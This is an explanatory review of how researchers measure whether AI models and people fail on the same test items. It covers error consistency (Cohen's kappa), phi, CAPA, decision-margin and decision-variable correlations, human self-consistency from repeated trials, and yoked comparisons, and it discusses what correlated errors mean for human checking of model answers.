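# Do models and people fail on the same items? Measuring and explaining trial-level agreement

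## What does it mean for a model and a person to fail on the same items?

Researchers who compare artificial intelligence models with people usually start with accuracy, the share of a test that each gets right. But a model and a person with the same score may have missed the same questions or entirely different ones. Some researchers in vision science, cognitive psychology and machine learning try to find out which by comparing results on each question, picture or problem.

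If a person and a model each score 80% on a 200-item test, each gets 40 items wrong, but the number they both get wrong can be anywhere from none to all 40. If their errors are unrelated, the model will fail on about 20% of the 40 items the person got wrong, just as it does on the rest of the test, so they will have about 8 errors in common.

A two-by-two table sorts the items by result: both right, only the person right, only the model right, and both wrong. Here are the four counts for several ways the errors could be distributed.

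| How the errors fall | Both right | Only the person right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error in common | 120 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Independent errors | 128 | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Moderate overlap | 136 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| All errors in common | 160 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The model and the person both have 80% accuracy in every row. These accuracies fix certain sums (the items that both got right and those that only the person got right must add up to 160), but not the individual cells. Counting the items that both got wrong requires the item-by-item record of both. The other three cells then follow by subtraction.

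Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, worked out the limits that two observers' accuracies place on their agreement. If the accuracies are p and q, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong cannot exceed 1 − |p − q| or fall below |p + q − 1|. For two scores of 80%, the range is 60% to 100%. For scores of 90% and 60%, it is 50% to 70%; the upper limit is 70% because the weaker observer must be the only one wrong on at least 30% of the items. Two unrelated observers would be expected to agree by chance on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the items, which is 68% if both score 80%. Raw agreement of 68% between two such observers is therefore no sign of similarity, and error consistency, the usual measure in this field, corrects for chance agreement.

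Real tables tend to fall between the extremes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares people and language models on 3,957 questions about matters such as deception, unsafe actions by AI agents and factual claims. Committees of three people, deciding by vote, got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. By subtraction, both were right on 49.8% and both wrong on 22.0%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only 13.0%. The committees and Sonnet therefore failed together far more often than expected by chance, but their results still differed on 28.2% of the questions.

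### Items, trials and the level of comparison

An *item* is one question, picture or problem in a test. A *trial* is one presentation of an item to one observer, and it yields one response. An *observer* is the person or model that responds, or a committee that votes, as in the study by Shi and colleagues. A *condition* is a group of items that the experimenters made or altered in the same way. In the data that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, ten people each classified 160 black silhouettes of objects, which makes one condition, 160 items and 1,600 trials. An image classifier that labels each silhouette once adds 160 trials. Line drawings of objects formed a separate condition.

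Comparing errors item by item requires both observers to respond to exactly the same items, though the order can differ if the experimenters can match up the responses afterwards. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend identical trials for people and algorithms, but accept sets with similar main features when identical ones aren't possible. Similar sets can support a claim about average accuracy, but they can't fill in a two-by-two table of right and wrong answers, because that requires both observers' responses to each item.

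Researchers make the comparison at three levels. The coarsest is the average for each condition. Cowley and colleagues showed 134 people five classes of computer-generated nonsense objects, with five examples of each, and then one example of a new class. The participants and an image classifier then sorted more objects into the six classes. On easy problems, the people were right on 94.6% of objects from the five familiar classes and the classifier on 92.7%. On objects from the new class, the people scored 95.8% and the classifier 54.4%. These averages show a large difference in what each could learn from a single example, but they don't show whether the few errors on the familiar classes fell on the same objects.

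At the next level down, researchers compare item accuracies, which are the share of people who get a given item right and the share of repeated runs in which a model does. This can reveal differences that averages hide, even within one model. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) ran each question 20 times unchanged and 20 times with irrelevant text added, then estimated the change in accuracy for each question. Many of these changes did not show up in aggregate accuracy. The questions affected by the added text also varied from model to model, with correlations between models near zero.

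The finest level of comparison is between two observers' single responses to the same item. A group's accuracy on an item can be perfectly stable even though its members disagree. If half of all people get an item right, two people picked at random will have the same result on it only half the time. So a model can predict very well which items people find hard and still agree only loosely with any one person.

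*Physion* (2021), a benchmark for predicting how physical scenes will unfold, has an analysis plan that covers all three levels. It compares each model's accuracy with the human mean for each type of scene. It correlates the model's response probabilities with the proportion of people who gave a particular response to each of 150 stimuli. It also measures how well the model's responses agree with each participant's, using the agreement between pairs of participants as the standard.

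The literature uses "trial-level" and "trial-by-trial" for both item accuracies and single responses, so "trial-level" figures from different papers may not be comparable. Geirhos and colleagues mean single responses, and they note that earlier work was limited by averaging over participants before comparing images. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025), a "trial" is a particular pair of shapes at particular angles that many people judge, which is an item under the definitions above. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) mixes the levels. Its measure of shared errors compares a vision model's one response to a silhouette with the share of ten people who recognised it. The model's result is either 0 or 1 and can never equal a share of 0.7, so a model that always sided with the majority would still fall short of full agreement.

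Many of these figures are correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that express how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together. A high correlation between item accuracies means that the items that are hard for people are mostly hard for the model too. A model that scored exactly 30 points below people on every item would still correlate with them perfectly. One can also correlate single responses by coding right as 1 and wrong as 0. In the example of 200 items, this gives −0.25 when the observers share no errors, 0 when their errors are independent, 0.25 for the moderate overlap of 16 errors, and 1 when they share all 40.

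Noise is the part of a response that the item does not explain. A person's attention may lapse, or a guess may happen to be right. People do not always give the same response when they see an item again, and a language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question differently on two runs. These accidents are unrelated across observers, so noise pulls the correlation between two observers towards zero even when the same items are hard for both. Averaging over many responses removes some of the noise, which is why a correlation between item accuracies is usually higher than one between single responses from the same experiment.

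### Green's molecular psychophysics

The idea of comparing responses one at a time comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. In 1964 the psychologist David Green published an article on how consistently listeners judge whether a faint sound is present. In such an experiment, the listener hears bursts of noise, some with a tone hidden in them, and reports after each burst whether the tone was there. Researchers can study how the percentage of correct reports grows as the tone gets louder, a pooled analysis that Green called "molar". In "molecular" psychophysics, they try to predict the response to each burst, since every burst of random noise is a little different and some may resemble a tone by accident. According to Geirhos and colleagues, Green thought the field should aim to predict responses to individual stimuli, not only percentages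 and averages over many people.

Hearing researchers analyzed individual trials well before anyone compared people with neural networks. In *A profile analysis model*, Berg (1992) related the stimulus to the response on each trial to estimate how much weight a listener gives each frequency in a complex sound and how variable the listener is.

Green also predicted that once models of perception became more advanced, accuracy would cease to be a good criterion for assessing and comparing them. Presumably, this is because a higher score is a step towards human performance while models do much worse than people, but once several different models reach the human score, it can no longer separate them. Image recognition has reached that point on ordinary photographs. In the data that Geirhos and colleagues used, people and standard image classifiers both scored around 96% on such pictures. The mental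 rotation model from 2025 is a similar case. It judged 96% of pairs correctly, yet its error consistency with two groups of people was 0.01 and 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Those two values rest on few errors, because the model misjudged only 4% of pairs.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, call prediction at the level of individual images "a much stricter requirement" than matching human accuracy. A model that matched human accuracy on every item would also match every condition average, but it could match those averages without matching the items. Shared errors are therefore a minimum requirement for showing that a model recognises objects the way people do, though Geirhos and colleagues say that meeting it would not settle the question.

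### When a person checks a model

Overlap also matters in practice, because many uses of AI rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a person checks each answer by working out their own. Each is wrong on 20% of the questions, so the model makes 200 mistakes. If the errors are independent, the person will also be wrong on 20% of those 200 and miss 40 mistakes, or 4% of all the questions. If the errors overlap moderately, so that the person is wrong on 40% of those 200, they will miss 80 mistakes, or 8%, even though their overall accuracy is still 80%. The number missed could range from zero with no overlap to 200 with complete overlap.

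Error consistency gives "moderately" an exact meaning. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two observers of equal accuracy, it equals the share of results that would produce the observed agreement if one observer copied them from the other and the rest were independent. If each is wrong on 20% of items and a quarter of the results are copied, both are wrong on 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8% of items. On questions with more than two possible answers, mistakes go unnoticed on at most 8% of items, because a person and a model can give different wrong answers, and the disagreement may prompt a second look.

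Assuming that people and models err independently is a poor default. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the committees were right on 62.5% of all questions but on only 36.7% of those that Sonnet got wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on 8.9% of items. If the errors were independent, the accuracies they report (49.9% for people and 68.9% for the model) would put that share at roughly 15%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also reports positively correlated errors between people and language models in forecasting. The correlation was quite strong on one set of questions and more modest on another. Prompts meant to make the models err differently from people mostly failed to reverse it.

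The overlap between human and model errors can grow while overall accuracy hardly changes. Shi and colleagues also had raters answer with help from Sonnet's three best candidate answers, shown in random order, each with a short rationale. Committee accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7% overall, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone. The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the help caused the drop.

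The overlap does further harm when the person does not know about it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses someone who combines their own evidence with a model's as if the two were independent. This person counts the shared evidence twice, and the expected error grows with the overlap. In the extreme case, a model that only repeats what the person already knows makes them more confident without giving them any new information.

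A second model may not be a good substitute for the person. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement due to higher accuracy alone. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the results of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and models. Always choosing the right answer when either source had it would have given a score of 74.9% with the two models, and 78.1% to 79.1% with one model and a human committee.

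## How is agreement on errors measured?

Researchers can reduce a two-by-two table of right and wrong answers to one number in several ways, and some measures also use information the table leaves out. We can compare them using the case of moderate overlap from the previous section's 200-item test, in which the person and the model are both right on 136 items, both wrong on 16, and each wrong alone on 24.

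### Error consistency

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items on which two observers are both right or both wrong. Here it is (136 + 16) / 200 = 0.76. The expected agreement, which two unrelated observers with 80% accuracy would reach by chance, is 0.68. Error consistency takes the agreement beyond that chance level and divides it by the room left above chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

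In the example, κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. A negative κ means that the observers share fewer errors than unrelated observers would.

The formula is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960 for comparing two people who sort the same cases into categories. Researchers usually apply it to the categories themselves, such as "cat" and "dog". Geirhos and colleagues applied it to whether each response was right, so the number of answers an observer can choose from does not matter. The name "error consistency" is a little loose, since items that both observers got right also count as agreement. Geirhos and colleagues kept the name because observers in such experiments are often right, which makes their few errors the most informative trials.

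An appendix to *More Accurate, Less Human* rewrites kappa in a form that shows how close it is to a correlation. The covariance of the two observers' results is the share of items both got right minus the product of their accuracies. Here, both got 136 of 200 items right, a share of 0.68 (by coincidence, the same as the expected agreement), so the covariance is 0.68 − 0.64 = 0.04. Kappa is twice this covariance divided by 1 minus the expected agreement, or 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. Phi, the ordinary correlation between two series of rights and wrongs, divides the same covariance by the product of the two standard deviations. Both standard deviations are 0.4 here, so phi is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25. Kappa always equals phi when the two accuracies are equal; otherwise kappa is closer to zero, unless both measures are zero.

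### What happens when the accuracies differ

Suppose that on another test of 200 items the person is right on 95% and the model on 70%, so that the person makes 10 errors and the model 60. The gap of 25 points limits observed agreement to 0.75. Expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68, so κ is at most 0.07 / 0.32, or about 0.22. In general, if the higher accuracy is p and the lower is q, the largest possible kappa is

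2q(1 − p) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

Phi has a limit too, though a looser one: 0.35 in this case.

Some published bounds on kappa are of little help for a particular pair of observers. Geirhos and colleagues give limits for each level of expected agreement. At 0.68 their upper limit is 1, because two observers who are both right on 80% of items have that expected agreement and could match perfectly. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive a bound from the difference in accuracy, d. Kappa cannot exceed (1 − d)² / (1 + d²), which is 0.53 for a difference of 25 points, but a pair can reach that value only if its accuracies are 62.5% and 37.5%. The exact formula is a better choice when both accuracies are known.

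Klein and colleagues prove that kappa is 0 when only one of the two observers makes errors, and undefined when neither does, because the formula then divides zero by zero. A kappa of 0 can therefore mean either that the two observers' errors are unrelated or that one observer made none.

Kappa corrects for accuracy but is not independent of it, as Geirhos and colleagues note. *More Accurate, Less Human* describes the two as free to vary independently, which is too strong given these limits. One could divide kappa by its maximum, and Klein and colleagues mention a similar proposal from 2020 to rescale it between its limits. However, the rescaled value is unstable when errors are few. In the example with 10 human errors, it falls from 1 to 0.86 if the model gets one of those 10 items right and misses another item instead.

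### The copy model

Klein and colleagues interpret kappa as the share of copied results, as mentioned in the previous section. If one observer copies the other's result on a random share c of the items and responds independently, with the same accuracy, on the rest, the two always agree on the copied items and agree at the chance rate e on the others. Their total agreement is therefore c + (1 − c)e. To calculate kappa, we subtract e, which leaves c(1 − e), and then divide by 1 − e, which leaves c.

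The original table fits this exactly. If the model copies the person on a quarter of the 200 items, both get 40 of those 50 items right and 10 wrong. On the other 150 they respond independently, so both are right on 96, each alone is wrong on 24, and both are wrong on 6. Adding the two sets together gives the table's counts of 136, 24, 24 and 16. The copying is only a way to picture how strong the agreement is, and it works only for values of zero or above.

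With unequal accuracies, kappa is the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies and on who copies from whom. For two-way results (right or wrong), the factor is 2a(1 − a) / (1 − e), where a is the accuracy of the observer who supplies the copied results. In the earlier example, the person is at 95%, the model is at 70%, and the highest possible kappa is 0.22. If the model copies from the person at that kappa, the factor is about 0.30 and the copied share is 74%. If the person copies from the model, the factor is about 1.31 and the copied share is 17%. Because the same kappa fits both copied shares, a low kappa between observers of unequal accuracy does not necessarily mean that few responses were copied.

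Klein and colleagues therefore recommend tests on which people are right half the time. The factor is then 1, and kappa equals the share of human results that the model copied, whatever the model's accuracy. But kappa is still limited. If people are right on 50% of items and a model on 90%, kappa cannot exceed 0.20, because a model that copied more than a fifth of the human results would be wrong on more than 10% of items.

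### Item accuracies and graded evidence

So far each observer has responded once to each item. Suppose the original test has 100 easy items, which the person and the model always get right, and 100 hard ones, which each gets right 60% of the time, independently and at random. On average, both will be right on the 100 easy items and 36 of the hard ones, both will be wrong on 16, and each will be wrong alone on 24. This is the familiar table with a kappa of 0.25, even though the person and the model find exactly the same items hard. Two observers who never change their answers, and who really do differ on 48 items, could produce the same table.

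Repeated responses to each item can distinguish the two situations. With enough of them, the correlation of item accuracies would be 1 for the easy and hard items, and 0.25 for the two observers who never change an answer. The correlation does not capture any constant gap in accuracy or, if the human responses come from a group, the differences between its members.

Averaging over people raises a correlation but hardly affects kappa. When *More Accurate, Less Human* scores a model against the item accuracies of ten people, the observed agreement equals the average from ten separate comparisons, and across 45 models kappa differed from the average of the separate kappas by at most 0.013. Averaging also leaves the covariance unchanged, but a correlation divides the covariance by how much each set of scores varies across items, and item accuracies vary less than single responses. With the easy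 and hard items, the correlation is 0.25 between single responses, 0.5 between one run of the model and the item accuracies of a large group, and 1 between two sets of item accuracies. The formula for kappa would give 0.25 in all three cases.

Many image classifiers always give the same answer to the same picture, so repeated runs add nothing. Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Decision-margin consistency*, get a graded value from the scores that a classifier computes for every category before it picks the highest. The model's decision margin on an item is

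(score of the correct category − highest score of any wrong category) / √2

If a model gives a picture of a dog a score of 7 for "dog", 5 for "cat", and less for everything else, the margin is (7 − 5)/√2, or about 1.4. If the picture showed a cat instead, the same scores would give −1.4. The sign shows whether the model was right, and the size shows how close the decision was. Dividing by √2 turns the difference into a geometric distance and does not affect any correlation.

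Researchers cannot observe such scores directly in people, so Alvarez and Konkle use the share of people who get each item right as an indirect index. They justify this with signal detection theory, which describes a decision as a comparison between noisy quantities of evidence. The stronger the evidence for the right option compared with its best rival, the less often noise leads to the wrong choice. Decision-margin consistency is the correlation, across items, between the model's margins and these human shares. The same approach can compare two models by their margins or two groups of people by their shares.

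The method assumes that people have no general preference for certain answers, a simplification that Alvarez and Konkle acknowledge. It also compares models with the average person, so it cannot show whether a model resembles any particular individual. Finally, the correlation measures how well the points fit a straight line, but margins have no upper limit while the share of correct answers cannot exceed 1. A model could therefore put all items in exactly the human order of difficulty and still have a correlation below 1.

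Decision variable correlation comes from the same theory. A decision variable is the amount of evidence that an observer compares with a threshold to choose between two options. A method from 2018 estimates the correlation between two observers' decision variables from their choices alone, but it works only for tasks with two options. Qian and colleagues instead use internal activity, either from the second-to-last layer of a neural network or from neurons recorded in a monkey's visual cortex. They take two categories at a time, say boats and cars, reduce each observer's activity to 25 dimensions and find the direction that best separates the two categories. A picture's position along that direction is its decision variable. They correlate two observers' decision variables for the same pictures, separately for boats and for cars, and average over all categories and pairs. If boats and cars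 were pooled, any two observers who could tell them apart would show a correlation.

This measure does not use the observer's answers. The monkeys in the recordings looked at the pictures without making decisions. Their "decision variable" is the evidence that the best linear readout could extract from the recorded neurons, and a monkey choosing between boats and cars might use something else.

*How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis* (2025), a study of depth perception, treats each observer's decision variable as the sum of a stimulus-driven part shared by both observers, a stimulus-driven part specific to that observer, and noise. The correlation between the two observers' decision variables is the covariance of the shared parts divided by the product of the two total standard deviations. If the shared part makes up a quarter of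 the variance in each observer, the correlation is 0.25, regardless of how much of the remaining variance is observer-specific and how much is noise. Qian and colleagues correct for noise by splitting the neurons or network units into halves.

They also argue that kappa mixes up evidence and bias. Suppose a test has 100 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and two observers both lean towards answering "dog". Each is right on 95% of the dogs and 65% of the cats, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Their accuracy is 80%, and kappa is 0.14 only because both make most of their errors on cats. The decision variable correlation would be 0. In a simulation by Qian and colleagues, shifting both observers' thresholds in the same direction changed kappa strongly but did not change the decision variable correlation. Whether this is a flaw in kappa depends on the purpose. Kappa suits a person who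 checks a model's answers and will miss a shared error whether it comes from bias or from poor evidence, but a researcher who wants to know whether two observers perceive pictures alike would want to remove the bias.

### Which wrong answer?

Two observers may be wrong on the same item and give different answers. Error consistency counts this as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes a chance-adjusted similarity, called CAPA, that does not. It has the same form as kappa, but observers agree only if they give the same answer. For multiple-choice questions with k options each, the expected agreement of two observers with accuracies p and q is

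pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (k − 1)

The division by k − 1 is there because unrelated observers who are both wrong will often pick different wrong options.

With four options per question, the expected agreement in the 200-item example is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If the person and the model give the same wrong answer on all 16 items that both get wrong, CAPA is 0.31. If they give different wrong answers on all 16, it is 0.08. If they match on a third of them, as expected if both pick wrong options at random, it is 0.15. Kappa is 0.25 in all three cases. With two options per question, there is only one wrong answer to choose, so CAPA reduces to error consistency.

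This expected agreement is calculated as if all wrong options were equally attractive. Many questions have one tempting wrong option, and two models that both choose it will look similar for that reason alone. Ordinary Cohen's kappa would account for such preferences by counting how often each observer gives each answer, but these counts aren't meaningful for multiple-choice questions, where "option B" means something different in each question.

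CAPA can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. Observed agreement is then the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its probabilities, and the average probability on the correct option replaces accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives an example with two questions and two options. One model assigns option A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other assigns it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models therefore favour A each time, which is right on the first question and wrong on the second. Error consistency is 1.00, while CAPA is 0.21.

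The lower value reflects both the models' difference in confidence and their uncertainty. Comparing the first model in this example with an exact copy of itself gives a CAPA of only 0.49, because two random draws from the same unsure model will often differ. A low CAPA can therefore mean that two models are dissimilar or merely that they are unsure. The version without probabilities avoids this problem and also works for people, who normally give just one answer.

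Misclassification agreement is a narrower measure that uses only the items both observers got wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) defines it as Cohen's kappa computed on the wrong answers themselves. In the 200-item example there are 16 such items. If the person and the model give the same wrong answer on 8 of them, and their general preferences for certain answers would produce 4 matches by chance, the value is (8 − 4) / (16 − 4) = 0.33. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses it alongside error consistency. Using both is sensible because misclassification agreement doesn't measure how often two observers fail together. It can be 1 even if they fail on the same items far less often than chance would produce.

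*More Accurate, Less Human* also reports how often a model gives the most common human answer, right or wrong. On items where most people make the same mistake, a model matches them only if it makes that mistake too. But the measure has no correction for chance, so high accuracy raises it on any test where the most common human answer is usually right.

### When two measures rank models differently

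This table gives the values for the 200-item example where the available information allows it.

| Measure | Value in the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.76 | The agreement that accuracy alone produces |
| Error consistency (kappa) | 0.25 | Which wrong answer, how close the decision was |
| Phi | 0.25 | The same, and part of any gap in accuracy |
| Correlation of item accuracies | 0.25 or 1 in the two cases above | Constant gaps in accuracy, which wrong answer |
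| Decision-margin consistency | Needs the model's scores | Constant gaps, people's response bias |
| Decision variable correlation | Needs internal activity or two-option choices | Response bias, evidence irrelevant to the task |
| CAPA without probabilities, four options | 0.08 to 0.31 | How close the decision was |
| Misclassification agreement | Needs the wrong answers | All items that either observer got right |

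Even kappa and phi, which use the same four counts, can rank two models in opposite order. Model A, from the example, has a kappa and phi of 0.25. Model B takes the same test and makes only 5 errors, all on items that the person also got wrong. Its kappa is lower than A's, at 0.19, but its phi is higher, at 0.32. Both values are the highest possible for B's accuracy, even though B correctly answers 35 of the 40 items that the person got wrong. Choosing between A and B therefore requires deciding whether "failing like a person" means making only errors that the person also made or making most of the person's errors.

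Different measures can also give different results for whole groups of observers. Using kappa, Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers agreed more with one another than people did. Alvarez and Konkle reanalysed the same human data with decision-margin consistency and found more agreement among people than among classifiers. Some of this reversal arises because kappa was computed between individuals, each responding once to each picture, while the human value for decision-margin consistency was computed between the averages of two groups. Qian and colleagues found that networks were about as similar to one another as two monkeys were, and they attribute some of the high kappas between classifiers to shared response biases.

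### Is correlation a proper measure of agreement?

Geirhos and colleagues did not compare kappa with a correlation coefficient because they considered correlation an unsuitable measure of agreement. The objection comes from medicine, where researchers often need to know whether two instruments or two examiners give the same results. If one thermometer always reads two degrees higher than another, their readings correlate perfectly but never match. *Reliability and measurement error*, a textbook chapter on medical tests, calls correlation coefficients "useless for assessing systematic error (bias)".

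The objection is sound when the question is whether a model can stand in for a person. The model in the previous section that scored 30 points below people on every item can't replace them, even though its correlation with them is perfect. But researchers who ask which items are hard usually want to leave the overall level out of the comparison and report it separately as accuracy. Correlation is also the only practical choice when the two sets of numbers have different units, as with a classifier's margins and the share of people who are right, because a margin of 1.4 can't be compared directly with a share of 0.7.

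When responses are scored only as right or wrong, the choice between kappa and phi matters less than the objection suggests. Both have the covariance in the numerator, and they are equal when the two observers are equally accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* credits both with adjusting for accuracy but criticizes both for ignoring probabilities and differences between wrong answers. Kappa also shares correlation's weakness of depending on the mix of items. Adding 200 items that both observers get right to the example raises both kappa and phi from 0.25 to 0.33, although nothing has changed on the original items.

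## How far do people agree with themselves and with each other on single trials?

Two observers can find the same items equally hard and still agree only weakly on single trials. In the previous section's test of 100 easy and 100 hard items, both observers always got the easy items right and got each hard item right with a probability of 0.6, yet their single responses had a correlation of only 0.25.

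This value follows from a short formula. Let p be the probability that an observer gets a particular item right, and let m be the average of p over all items, which is the observer's expected accuracy. If two observers have the same p on every item and respond independently, both get an item right with probability p². The expected share of items that both get right is therefore the mean of p². To get the covariance of their results, we subtract the product of their accuracies, m². But the mean of p² minus m² is just the variance of p. Each observer's own results are ones and zeros with a mean of m, and such a series has a variance of m(1 − m). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation:

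r = variance of the item probabilities / [m(1 − m)]

In the example, m is 0.8 and every p is 0.2 above or below it, so the variance of p is 0.04. Dividing this by the total variance, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, gives 0.25. The remaining 0.12 of the variance comes from luck on the hard items.

An observer and a perfect duplicate can have any correlation from 0 to 1, depending on the test:

| Item probabilities | Mean accuracy | Correlation between identical observers |
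|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every item | 0.80 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 1 on half the items, 0.6 on the rest | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 on 80% of items, 0 on the rest | 0.80 | 1 |

In the first row of the table, the two observers are identical and kappa is still 0. This is a counterexample to Geirhos and colleagues' interpretation of a kappa of 0 as a sign of independent processing strategies. A low kappa between a model and a person means little until we know what kappa people reach on the same test.

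### Showing people the same pictures twice

The most direct way to measure the noise in a person's responses is to show them the same items again. Alvarez and Konkle recruited 45 people online and showed each of them 80 images, twice each, from a set of 160 edge images used in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments. Edge images look like line drawings. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask that cut off further processing, and the person chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". Each image always had the same mask, so a change of mask could not explain a change of answer. People were right on 80% of trials.

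Kappa between a person's first and second responses was 0.54 on average. It was 0.31 between two people's first responses, almost the same as the 0.32 in the original experiment. At 80% accuracy, two results match on about 85% of images when kappa is 0.54 and about 78% when it is 0.31, compared with 68% by chance.

Alvarez and Konkle describe people's agreement with themselves as only slightly higher than their agreement with each other, but the gap is large enough to matter. If everyone had the same chance of getting each item right, people would agree with others as often as with themselves. The gap suggests that some images are reliably harder for one person than for another.

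They also found a correlation of 0.55 between first and second responses, squared it to get 0.31, and concluded that up to 69% of the variance in single responses could be noise. The formula above gives about 45%, because the correlation between two equally noisy responses is already the share of variance that comes from the items and doesn't need to be squared.

When Alvarez and Konkle averaged each person's two responses to an image, the correlation between two people rose from 0.33 to 0.43, as expected from less noise. Averaging doesn't change the covariance between people, but when two responses correlate at 0.55, their average has only (1 + 0.55)/2 = 0.775 times the variance of a single response, and 0.33/0.775 is 0.43. With more repetitions, the variance would fall toward 0.55 times that of a single response, and the correlation between people would approach 0.33/0.55 = 0.60.

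This estimate assumes that the second response is independent of the first. Alvarez and Konkle warn that priming, adaptation and learning from repetition can violate this assumption. A person who remembers an image and repeats their earlier answer will look more consistent than their perception is. In that case, 0.55 is too high, and two people's item probabilities are more alike than 0.60 suggests.

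Measuring one person's probabilities directly takes many repetitions of each image. In Alvarez and Konkle's simulations, a person with a true accuracy of 75% on an image would have to see it about 300 times before the estimate was reliably within 5 points. With 10 repetitions, the estimate could fall anywhere between 50% and 100%. Most studies therefore settle for two responses per person or average over many people.

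### Can a model agree with a person more than the person does?

Psychophysicists have long repeated items in a method called "double pass". *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* explains that if the stimulus is identical both times, any difference between the responses must come from inside the observer. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies the method outside vision, to the task of deciding whether a string of letters is a word. It cites an estimate that the method is precise to within 10–20%, depending on the number of trials and observers.

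A model's raw agreement with a person can exceed that person's agreement with themselves or with other people, although many researchers treat these as the most a model could achieve. Suppose the test of easy and hard items has two options per question. A person who took it twice would give matching answers on 76% of items. A model that is always right would match the person on 80%, because it has no noise of its own, although its kappa with them would be 0.

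*The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* gives the limits for tasks with two options. If a person repeats their answer on a share x of items, the best possible model agrees with them on a share between

x and (1 + √(2x − 1)) / 2

For x = 0.76, the highest agreement a model can reach is between 0.76 and 0.86, depending on how the noise is distributed across items. If the person gives their preferred answer 86% of the time on every item, a model that always gives that answer will agree with them 86% of the time. If the person is perfectly consistent on 52% of items and guesses on the rest, no model can do better than 0.52 + 0.24 = 0.76. The example with easy and hard items falls between these two cases.

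*Modeling second-order boundary perception* used a double pass as an upper bound in this way. Five people each judged 1,000 images twice, and the experimenters fitted models to each person's responses to 3,000 other images. For the two best types of model, the median difference between the model's agreement with a person and that person's agreement with themselves was 0.022 or less. These models did well, but the formula still allows for a better one, and a comparison of five people could easily miss a small difference.

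Language models' answers can be noisy too. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared language models with individual participants in two-choice experiments on made-up words. It ran each model three times and used the majority answer. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on only 32% of items in one experiment and 36% in the other. Three coin tosses would match 25% of the time, so many of those majority answers were probably close to arbitrary. Such a model could agree poorly with people even if it favored the same answer as they did on every item.

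### Yoked comparisons

Comparing two people raises a further problem, because a response can depend on earlier trials. By the sixtieth trial, a person has had practice and feedback, has seen related items, and may be tired. If one person meets an item on trial 5 and another meets it on trial 65, they face the same item in different circumstances. A yoked comparison avoids this by giving both observers exactly the same sequence:

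1. Record every trial that one person received, in order, along with the instructions and the rules for feedback.
2. Give the same sequence to a second person, and to the model as one continuous run, so that earlier trials can influence later ones.
3. Match the responses by trial number and compute kappa, once between the two people and once between the model and a person.
4. Repeat this with other people and other sequences, and average each kind of comparison separately.

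This holds constant the order, the earlier examples, the amount of practice and when fatigue is likely to set in. Feedback is harder to equalize. If observers are told only whether their own answer was right, two people who respond differently will also learn different things.

Agreement between two yoked people is a fair baseline for agreement between one run of a model and one person, because both comparisons use one response per observer on every trial. A correlation between the averages of two large groups would be too high a standard and would make the model look less human than it is. A kappa of 0.25 between a model and a person looks low on a scale that goes up to 1, but less so compared with the 0.31 that people reached with each other on the edge images.

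Experimenters can find out how much the sequence itself matters by adding a group that sees similar or identical items without the original continuity. In *Visual resemblance and communicative context constrain the emergence of graphical conventions*, Hawkins, Sano and colleagues (2021) had pairs of people play a drawing game in which one person sketched an object and the other tried to pick it out from four similar ones. The sketches became simpler as the same objects recurred, and it was unclear whether outsiders could still understand them.

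New viewers then saw either the drawings from a single pair (the yoked group) or a sequence pieced together from many pairs (the shuffled group). Both groups had the same amount of practice and the same incentives. Accuracy improved by 15.8 percentage points in the yoked group and 5.6 in the shuffled group, so about 10 points of the yoked group's improvement came from following one pair's drawings. Hawkins and colleagues compared the groups' average accuracy and did not use this comparison to measure agreement on individual drawings.

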